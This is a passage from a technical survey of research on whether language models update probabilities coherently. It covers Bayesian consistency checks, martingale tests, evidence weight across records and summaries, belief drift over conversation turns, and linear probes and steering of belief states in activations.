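The objection to error measures is sound, but it doesn't fully explain this result. The negation check also uses an error measure that a model can satisfy by always answering 0.5, yet GPT-4 did much better on it than GPT-3.5-turbo. The small sample may matter more. The Bayes' rule check used only 51 sets of questions, so the percentages correspond to 35 violations for GPT-3.5-turbo and 30 for GPT-4. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to be consistent about negations, its Bayes' rule violations rose to 35. The change of prompt made as much difference as the change of model, so the study provides little evidence about whether larger models are more coherent.

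A later test also found no clear benefit from model size. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, showed seven instruction-tuned models part of a patient's medical record and measured the probability each model assigned to diabetes, before and after revealing the rest. They also asked each model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and computed the posterior that these likelihoods implied.

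The average squared gap between the measured and computed posteriors ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. Llama, the most coherent model, was the smallest of the three open-weight ones. But this is again an error measure, and the models had to reply with a single letter, T or F, which probably pushes confident models' probabilities towards 0 or 1. The comparison may therefore be unfair to them.

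### Coherence over many observations

Imran and colleagues test one piece of evidence at a time, but evidence accumulates over a conversation. Filbry and colleagues use a version of twenty questions in which they ask the model how probable each answer would be for each animal, combine those probabilities using Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the model's own belief after each question. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects the size of the updates as well as their direction.

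Without reasoning, all five open-weight models became clearly incoherent after only a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Coherence can also decline in longer interactions when researchers read the beliefs from a model's activations, as Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

### The martingale test

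Another coherence check doesn't need likelihoods. A reasoner's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the next observation, so if it expects to become more confident, it should already be more confident now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

After seven heads in ten flips, a reasoner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.667. Another head would raise this to 0.692 and a tail would lower it to 0.615. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667, which equals the current probability.

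Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into an experiment. They showed a model a series of observations, let it generate more of the series, and repeated this many times to see whether its average prediction drifted. The generated data contain no new information about the world, so the average prediction should stay the same, which is the martingale property. In one example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last.

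Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. After seeing 50 observations resembling coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner when they generated 25 more, but they deviated more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed in a task about symptoms and disease. They concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian.

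Failures on long continuations need careful interpretation because the chance of going off track grows with length. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers.

Passing the test doesn't show that updates are the right size. For example, a model might give its current belief only as much weight as one new flip, which is roughly what Gupta and colleagues' results imply for Gemma 2 2B. If this model gives heads a probability of 0.70, a head raises it to 0.85 and a tail lowers it to 0.35. The average, weighted by the model's own probabilities for heads and tails, is still 0.70, so the model passes even though a single flip accounts for half of its new belief.

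Falck and colleagues' other check detects this fault better. It measures the variation among a model's continuations, which should shrink at a known rate as the model sees more real data. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, the variation shrank too slowly, as expected if their evidence weight stopped growing.

### What later work made of the martingale test

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations rule out exact Bayesian inference and measure how much higher the models' log loss is than an exact Bayesian predictor's. After 256 coin-like observations, the difference was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. For comparison, predicting a fair coin flip at 50% gives a log loss of one bit.

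The increases in log loss are small, but log loss penalizes moderate errors only lightly. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order in which it reads the same flips. Its expected log loss rises by an average of only 0.036 bits, although its belief swings by 20 percentage points for no good reason. A forecaster might accept that, but for someone who tracks beliefs turn by turn, the swing could be larger than the effect of a real clue.

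Results on multiple-choice questions are somewhat different. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same question repeatedly, with all their earlier answers visible. In their example with Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The researchers interpret this as the model reaching a coherent belief that it can't access immediately.

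But the settled belief was often worse. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% when the researchers used its long run of repeated answers. Starting the run with five answers from separate queries reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%, but the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions reduced the drift further and, with five starting answers, lowered the calibration error on these questions to 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift doesn't by itself produce calibration.

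*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to written reasoning. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated its belief at the start and at the end. The score is the slope from regressing the change in belief on the initial belief, and it should be zero. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move further towards whatever they first favoured.

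Random errors in the initial estimates can't explain a positive slope, since they would push it below zero. A habit of hedging early and committing at the end could explain it, even if the underlying belief stayed the same. Growing more confident would also be justified if the first estimates were too cautious. In forecasting, though, higher scores went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that much of the added confidence was unjustified. The researchers didn't find this link in a task about accepting or rejecting scientific papers.

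### What coherence implies about accuracy

If a model's probabilities contradict one another, at least one of them must be wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which. Fluri and colleagues base their method on this point. However, a model can be coherent and still wrong about everything, and it can perform well without being fully coherent. The researchers found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, noticeably changed its evaluation of about 20% of test positions when they rotated or mirrored the board in ways that make no difference to the game.

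*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports a strong correlation between forecasters' Brier scores and their consistency on questions about conditional probabilities. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing forecasters before the outcomes are known. But making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, since the correlation could exist because more capable models are better at both.

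Two studies compared a model's direct belief with the one computed from its own likelihoods, and got different results. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes task, the computed posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the direct one for every model except GPT-4o. The extra measurements usually made the models' direct predictions worse than their priors. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that updates that departed from Bayes' rule often led to better task results than exact Bayesian computation. They infer that the models' likelihoods misdescribe the world.

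This can happen when pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose two symptoms nearly always occur together, and each alone makes a disease four times as likely relative to the alternative. Someone who asks the model for each likelihood separately and multiplies them gets odds of 16 to 1 from an even start, or 94%. The right answer is close to 4 to 1, or 80%, because the second symptom adds almost no information. A model that made only 38% of the combined update would reach 74%, which is closer to the right answer than 94% is.

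## Testing whether the same probability means the same belief

A model can give the exact probability without holding the belief that the evidence supports, because one number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. With a uniform prior, both should give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. If that toss lands heads, the first observer should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

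The two beliefs differ in evidence weight, the number of new observations each is worth. Ignoring the prior, the first observer's belief has a weight of 2 and the second's has a weight of 40. Igoe and colleagues use the similar phrase "weight of evidence" for a different quantity, the log Bayes factor, which measures how far evidence shifts belief from one hypothesis towards another. If the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads a quarter of the time and three quarters of the time, twenty heads and twenty tails favour neither, so the log Bayes factor is zero, but an estimate of the coin's bias based on those forty tosses still has an evidence weight of 40.

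### Deriving the weight from two slopes

Suppose an exact reasoner sees n tosses with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. If the prior is worth w₀ tosses, α of them heads, the final probability of heads is

p = (α + nπ + mκ) / (w₀ + n + m)

This is a straight-line formula, p = c + aπ + Sκ. The slope a = n / (w₀ + n + m) is what remains of the old belief, and S = m / (w₀ + n + m) is the pull of the new tosses. Dividing one by the other removes the shared denominator, so a/S = n/m, and

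w = m · a / S = n

For 64 old tosses, 16 new ones and a uniform prior worth two tosses, a is 0.78, S is 0.195 and w is 64. To estimate these values for a language model, a researcher varies the proportion of heads in the old and new tosses and fits the two slopes, a and S. If old records with 25% and 75% heads lead to final readings 0.30 apart, a is 0.60. If new tosses with 25% and 75% heads lead to readings 0.20 apart, S is 0.40. Then w is 16 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 24, so the model gives its 64 old tosses the weight of 24.

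An advantage of using a ratio is that w stays the same when a readout squeezes all probabilities towards the middle, because both slopes shrink by the same factor. The measure is unreliable when S is close to zero, because the evidence weight grows without limit as the model responds less to the new tosses.

### Six ways of setting the same belief

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, applied this method to nine open-weight chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They set beliefs about a coin in six ways:

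| Method | What the model receives | Correct evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | the individual tosses, in order | number of tosses |
| Summary | the numbers of heads and tails | stated total |
| Report | a probability from a source with a stated track record | depends on trust in the source |
| Instruction | an order to assume a certain probability | unlimited |
| Steering | a record, plus a vector added to the model's activations | same as the record |
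| Transplant | activations from the end of a long record, copied into a short one | same as the long record |

The steering vector is the average activation after mostly-heads records minus the average after mostly-tails records, so adding it should raise the probability the model assigns to heads.

After each preparation, the researchers took two readouts. The *continuation* is the probability of "H" against "T" after the words "Next outcome:". The *estimate* is the model's answer to a question, either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the percentage chance that the next toss is heads. An exact reasoner would give the same number each time. The researchers then inserted new tosses, usually 16, and measured again. They ran the six models with up to 32 billion parameters on their own hardware and read token probabilities. For the three largest models, they used sampled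 answers.

The simplest comparison used records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other, and added the same 16 tosses to both. After a record, Qwen3-8B's estimate was 12 points higher if the new tosses were mostly heads than if they were mostly tails. After a summary, the gap was 26 points. It should have been about 10 in both cases. In four of the six local models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved equally in both cases, and by about the right amount.

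The next table shows how many tosses the 64 were worth in every model. "Count" and "next" are the two estimate questions.

| Model | Record, count | Summary, count | Record, next | Summary, next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
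| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated the records as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summaries as worth 9 to 151, when the correct weight was 64. With a weight of 9, sixteen new tosses make up almost two thirds of the evidence; with 151, they make up about a tenth. The correct share is a fifth. Larger models didn't give weights closer to 64. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six local models and 2.5 in the three largest. When asked about the next toss, the largest models treated records and summaries alike, but gave both half the correct weight or less.

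Some of the extreme values come from averaging different kinds of answer. After a summary and new tosses, Qwen3 235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers to the count question. If half of a model's answers repeat the old proportion and the other half combine all the tosses correctly, the calculated weight is 146, although no single answer reflects a belief worth 146 tosses. The weight still predicts how far the average answer will move, but it is less informative about how the model reaches any single answer.

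### The effects of layout and wording

The number of tosses stated in a summary had little effect on the smaller models. When it rose from 8 to 64, their evidence weights changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5, whereas the correct factor is 8. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight rose fifteenfold. The larger local models thus responded more strongly to the stated total, sometimes too strongly.

Line breaks also affected the response, as message breaks did in BayesBench. Llama 3.1 8B's continuation responded to 16 new tosses with a slope of 0.36 when they started a new line after a record of 64, and with a slope of zero when they continued the record's line. The correct slope is 0.20 in both cases.

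The question asked had an even larger effect on how much weight the models gave a reported probability. When Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B never revised the reported figure. When they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it gave the same report as much weight as 54 tosses. The same change of question reduced the weight Qwen3-8B gave the report from 288 tosses to 10. Two statistically equivalent questions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how readily a model revises a reported probability.

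The researchers fixed seven predictions before running the three larger local models. Two predicted that the weight depends on the question and the form of the evidence, and these held in five of six cases. The other five were about the exact pattern, and they held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could evaluate. These results support the general finding well, but they also give reason not to assume that a ratio measured in one model applies to another.

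### Continuing a sequence and stating an estimate

In the smaller models, the two readouts often respond to different information. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's continuation follows the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74, while the slope for its estimate of the expected count is 0.02. After a reported probability, the slope is 0.01 for the continuation and 0.99 for the estimate. A researcher who measured only the continuation would conclude that the model responds to tosses but not to reported probabilities, and one who measured only the estimate would conclude the reverse.

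The likely reason is that the tasks require different computations. To continue a string of letters, a model can reproduce the recent mixture without representing the proportion as a number. To state an estimate, it has to turn 64 letters into a number, but if the number is reported to it, it only has to repeat it. When Qwen3-8B counted the heads aloud first, the slope of its estimate against the record rose from 0.20 to 0.96. Some larger models seem to turn the letters into a number without counting aloud. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate had a slope of 0.97 this way, although it gave the exact number of heads in only 7% of cases.

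The continuation also gave low weights. A record of 64 flips was worth 17 flips in Llama 3.1 8B and between 3 and 7 in Qwen3-8B. Gupta and colleagues' results implied a weight of only about one flip for the same Llama model, probably in large part because they wrote the flips as a running sentence. When Li and colleagues wrote 100 flips in a similar sentence, the last 50 almost completely determined the prediction.

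Only three local models had a continuation good enough for measuring weights. Gemma 3 12B's token readout moved against the new evidence, Qwen3-32B's stayed close to certainty of heads, and Gemma 3 27B's was almost deterministic. A token readout therefore can't be assumed to work on a new model.

Readouts can also disagree about a model's confidence in its own answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several measures on the same question-and-answer transcripts. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. A third measure, *P(True)*, is the probability of the "true" option when the model is asked whether its proposed answer is true. It barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because when a model changes its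 answer, its confidence applies to a different claim. A belief curve for a fixed target concept avoids that complication, but stated confidence can still fall with the number of turns alone.

One number could predict all of a model's current answers but not how they will change after the next observation. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one inferred number predicts most of a strong model's written answers is therefore consistent with the findings about evidence weight.

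### Recovering the weight by reading again

Li and colleagues propose that models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief. Each time a model answers, it estimates the weight of that evidence again from the text it attends to, so the estimate changes with the layout and the question.

Their steering experiment fits this account in the two 8-billion-parameter models. The vector changed the continuation as much as a real difference between records would have. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of that change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% when the change came from a real difference between records. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the change in place, so the new evidence reduced it, not just the extra text. On the rereading account, the steered change fades because no tosses in the text support the steered belief.

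In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief withstood new evidence at least as well as a natural one. Three quarters of that model's layers carry a running internal state forward, which might let it retain the change made by the steering vector. The researchers steered no other model with this design, so they couldn't separate the design's effect from that of other differences. Transplants had almost no effect on weight in any model where the test was possible. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record had a weight of about 2 tosses with or without the copied activations, compared with 21 for the long record.

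Another experiment in Llama 3.1 8B hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from all the text after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so a running tally could have survived. But the record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its former value, and its evidence weight fell to 29%. These drops support the view that the model rereads the tosses, though the researchers acknowledge that they don't rule out a separate store of evidence weight.

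Rereading needn't produce errors, since a model that counted all 64 tosses correctly every time would always give them the right weight. Although the account explains why presentation matters so much, it doesn't explain why a particular model gives a summary too much weight rather than too little.

The reasoning experiments come closest to a direct test. Three models answered the next-toss question both immediately and after written reasoning. Without reasoning, they gave 64 earlier tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses when shown a record and 16 to 107 when shown a summary. With reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the result, its answer matched the miscount in 179 of 183 cases. Reasoning therefore corrected the weight more reliably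 than it corrected the estimate. Median token use with reasoning ranged from 1,926 to 11,149 for a record of 64 tosses plus the new ones.

Three commercial models did better than the open ones, though in a slightly different format that asked for a whole number. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 66, while GPT-6 Sol gave the record 67 to 72 and the summary 39 to 49. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, but Gemini used reasoning tokens on only 5% of prompts. The finding that larger models are no better therefore applies to open-weight models that answer immediately and not to the best commercial systems, although outsiders can't see what computation precedes those systems' replies.

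The direction of the error can vary between models, which is a practical difficulty for systems that replace old conversations with summaries. A summary can make a belief too easy to change in one model and too hard to change in another, even if both models give the right answer when the summary is written.

### Beliefs that move without evidence

Beliefs can also drift, changing after a turn that contains no information about the hidden state. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), often the starting point for this concern, reports that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. But the debates supplied arguments, so these changes don't count as drift. The questions also have no hidden fact to show how large the changes should have been.

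The reading experiments are more relevant. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. To see whether particular arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues removed the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. In a smaller test on selected texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its answers 90% of the time after reading the full conservative texts and 83 to 90% of the time after reading them with sentences removed. The researchers attribute the shifts to the broader framing of the texts, which is plausible. But the texts could be as long as 80,000 words, and what remained still revealed the writer's politics. The test shows that the shifts didn't depend on the most obviously relevant sentences, but the remaining text could still have contained evidence.

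In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the same instructions in full at the start. When the pieces arrived together as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. Models often guessed at missing details early and then relied on those guesses.

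One follow-up test isolates the effect of the transcript. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received such a list without the earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier turns must have lowered the score. These scores measure task performance rather than belief, but a guess that stays in the transcript and acts as evidence would distort a belief curve in the same way.

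*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the interpretation, attributing the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. This could well be right about ordinary requests, where the user's intention is itself a hidden state, but a game with explicit rules leaves less room for such misunderstandings. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in twenty questions and a city-guessing game, models were almost equally accurate whether they received the clues through a conversation or in a single summary.

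Confidence was less stable. Zhang and colleagues replaced an informative clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering "Yes". Across 40 combinations of model, game and readout, confidence changed significantly in 27 with the real clue and in 18 with the empty exchange. In the city game, the empty exchange raised Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) by 11.75 percentage points, compared with 9.69 for the real clue. For Qwen2.5 72B, the empty exchange raised it by 14.61 points, about half the effect of a real clue.

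The same researchers recommend asking whether the clues are *sufficient* to identify the answer, partly because this measure tends to fall after an uninformative turn. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 14.27% to 2.97% in the city game. They take the fall as a sign that the measure tracks evidence. Under Bayes' rule, however, the fall is an error, because an uninformative turn should leave the belief unchanged. Alternatively, the model may treat such a turn as a sign that the clues are poor, in which case the turn wasn't neutral.

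The balance of "yes" and "no" answers in a transcript can affect the probability a model gives to its next answer. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models a series of yes/no judgments before a new, unrelated item from the same field. The history changed the probability of answering "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier turns had the same effect as fifty. Temkit describes the change as a pull towards the more common answer, but by the paper's own definition its negative average score would mean a push away from it, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levelled off in longer interactions, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. If this holds for belief readouts, a handful of neutral turns should reveal most of the drift.

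### Controls for a belief curve

The probability of the target concept could rise because of the evidence, the number of turns or the wording of the transcript. Six controls can narrow down the cause. It makes sense to run them in the following order because the first three test whether the answers change the belief at all. If the answers don't change it, there is little point in measuring the belief's weight.

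1. **Add neutral turns.** Replace the informative turns with the same number of uninformative ones, with varied replies so that they don't all say "yes". The curve should stay flat. If it rises, the length of the conversation or a growing readiness to guess accounts for some of the original rise. If it falls, the original curve may understate what the model learned.

2. **Shuffle the answers, then reverse them.** Shuffling means giving the existing answers to different questions, which preserves the balance of "yes" and "no". If the target rises as much as before, the questions or the turn count are responsible. Reversing every answer should lower the target's probability relative to other candidates. If both changes have the expected effect, the model is using the answers, though perhaps by the wrong amount.

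3. **Track matched wrong concepts.** Choose other words with a similar length, frequency and starting probability. A word that the answers have ruled out should fall; if it rises with the target, the model has probably just become readier to name things. A wrong word that still fits should rise with the target until an answer separates them. The words also need to appear equally often in the transcript. In Tran's experiments, models readily adopted an answer that the user supplied, whether it was right or wrong, while simply asking again corrected almost nothing.

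4. **Reword the prompts.** Vary both the transcript and the elicitation prompt without changing their meaning. The spread of the readings shows how large a change must be to count. Qwen3-8B's estimate followed the same kind of record with slopes of 0.20, 0.66, 0.36 and 0.07 under four versions of the question. If a result survives only one wording, it describes the model's response to that prompt.

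5. **Use a second readout.** Multiple choice or compatibility questions can supplement the target's token probability. If both readouts change together, a claim about belief is easier to defend. If only one changes, the claim should name that readout. The other isn't necessarily faulty, since a model may be able to use information for one task and not for another.

6. **Add new evidence after the reading.** Copy the conversation, append the same new clue to each copy, and measure again without altering the original. For coin tosses, this gives the evidence weight. For a secret word, equal probabilities for the target aren't enough to make two states comparable. If the target is an apple with a probability of 0.25, learning that the secret is a fruit changes nothing when all the rivals are fruits, but settles the matter when they are all furniture. A fair comparison is between a full transcript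 and an accurate summary of the same game. If the two start with the same probability and the new clue moves them by different amounts, the summary has preserved the model's answer without preserving its belief.

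## Looking for belief states in a model's activations

The controls described so far can show that a model's answers respond to the evidence, but not that the network represents a belief, because different beliefs can produce the same output probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), includes a simple example in which a source keeps repeating three steps, writing 0, then 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the step that comes next.

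An observer who has seen no symbols gives each step a 1/3 probability of being next. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be "write 0" or "write 1". In all three cases, the next symbol has a 0.5 chance of being 0, so the beliefs differ only in their predictions for later symbols. For example, if the next symbol is 0, the observer who had seen "01" is certain that another 0 will follow, while the one who had seen "10" is certain that a 1 will.

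A language model could get all of these predictions right without representing the belief along the way, since it has access to all the preceding text at every step. Researchers have to look at its activations to find out whether it does represent the belief.

### How a linear probe reads a distribution

For each token, a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. A *linear probe* is a formula that converts the list, a, into an estimate of the belief, b:

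b ≈ Wa + c

W is a table of weights with one row for each possible hidden state, and c is a list of constants. The researcher runs the model on many texts, computes the exact posterior for each, and chooses the W and c that give the smallest squared error. The researcher then tests the probe on other texts. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in the exact posteriors that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average posterior.

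This procedure provides little evidence about whether the model's own updates are the right size. Suppose the activations encode a belief that always moves only 40% as far from the average as it should. Fitting will make the weights 2.5 times as large to compensate, and the decoded belief will be perfect. A high R² therefore shows that the activations contain the information needed for the right belief, but not how strongly the model responds to that information.

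### Transformers trained on a hidden Markov process

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from *hidden Markov models*. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each step emits a token with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If T(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one state to another, an exact observer updates a belief η like this:

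new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each exact belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotted together, these points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The transformer was trained only to predict the next letter from the earlier ones, but a linear probe on the 64 numbers in its final residual stream reproduced the fractal closely.

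The researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the data and got a similar error on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design alone. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

A linear formula can convert Mess3's next-token probabilities into beliefs and back, so the probe might be detecting predictions rather than beliefs. A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between decoded beliefs matched the distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This geometry was present in all the layers taken together but not in any single layer.

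This evidence is correlational, and Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updating. A failed probe also would not prove that a belief is missing, since they mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up on the mechanism, argues that attention, which combines information from different tokens, changes the ideal update in predictable ways.

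### The objection that the probe computes the belief

A probe might itself compute the belief from simpler information in the activations. In the box of coins, the exact log odds are a weighted sum of the numbers of heads and tails. If a network's activations contained only these two counts, a linear probe could learn the weights and give the exact log odds, even though the network had only counted heads and tails.

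When the hidden state changes over time, counts are not enough, but a probe could still use a lookup table. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, prove that a prediction based on the last n tokens can be a linear function of a list with one entry for each possible string of n tokens. For strings of four tokens drawn from three letters, the list has 81 entries, which fit easily in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers but not in one of 64. Dai and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a single hidden Markov model and found that it works much like this. Its attention went mostly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of a predictor that uses only the last eight.

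Shuffling the beliefs doesn't answer the objection. Nothing in a text can predict a belief assigned to it at random, so the shuffled probe would fail whether the network or the probe did the inference. Three other tests are more useful:

- Fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. If it does as well, the network's processing has added nothing.
- Fit it to a similar network that had no reason to learn the belief.
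- Change the belief in the activations and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

Several recent papers treat the last test as essential. Dai and colleagues found that the earlier layers of pretrained models contained information that later computation bypassed. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends this work to interacting agents, calls probes insufficient on their own and adds an experiment that replaces beliefs in the activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also requires any proposed set of internal states to predict transitions in held-out data.

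### Belief states in off-the-shelf models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained on such processes. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language model had to work out the process and track its hidden state at the same time. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

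Qwen3.5 9B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, and the researchers fitted each probe on 1,000 positions. A probe with more weights than examples can fit any targets perfectly, so only its score on the other 4,000 positions is informative. As a baseline, the researchers also made imitation sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before. For most of the processes, probes recovered beliefs based on longer histories better from the real sequences than from the imitations. But probes also scored surprisingly high on the imitations in three of the four families of processes. The difference between the real and imitation scores is therefore better evidence of belief tracking than an R² of 0.99.

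The interventions provide stronger evidence. Balcells and colleagues changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, and were sometimes more accurate than the unmodified model's usual predictions. Injecting a random belief did not have this effect. However, the next-token prediction is a linear function of the belief, so the intervention may work only by changing that prediction. They also steered beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-token prediction unchanged. They could detect this change in later layers, but couldn't establish that it affects later predictions.

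In most cases, a linear readout fitted to the activations came closer to the true next-letter probabilities than the model's own output did. So even when a belief can be decoded well from the activations, the model's output probabilities may be further from the Bayesian answer than the readout's.

A model's belief about a quantity may lie along a curve in its activations rather than a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the average of the numbers changed, the activations traced a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 could produce predictions centred on 500, but with far too wide a spread. Moving them along the curve mostly preserved the spread. A weak result from ordinary steering could therefore mean that the researcher pushed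 in the wrong direction, even if the model does use the belief.

All of these studies started from a known hidden state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for belief-like shapes without a known hidden state. Only one of the 13 candidates had support from both prediction and steering, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

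Sequences of F and Q are very different from language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid an artificial process inside English prose. A teacher model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model along one of eight directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. The direction in use was the hidden state. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea chose unrelated directions, so only the order of the switches connected neighbouring states.

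Each token depended only on the visible text and the current state, so the exact posterior over states was computable. An ideal observer with access to the teacher and the switching probabilities could identify the current state 76.2% of the time. Each token provided only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. A state lasted about 20 tokens, so it typically provided 1 to 2 nats in total, less than the 2.08 nats needed to identify one of eight equally likely states.

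Jerpelea then trained a student model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear probe on its best layer recovered the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

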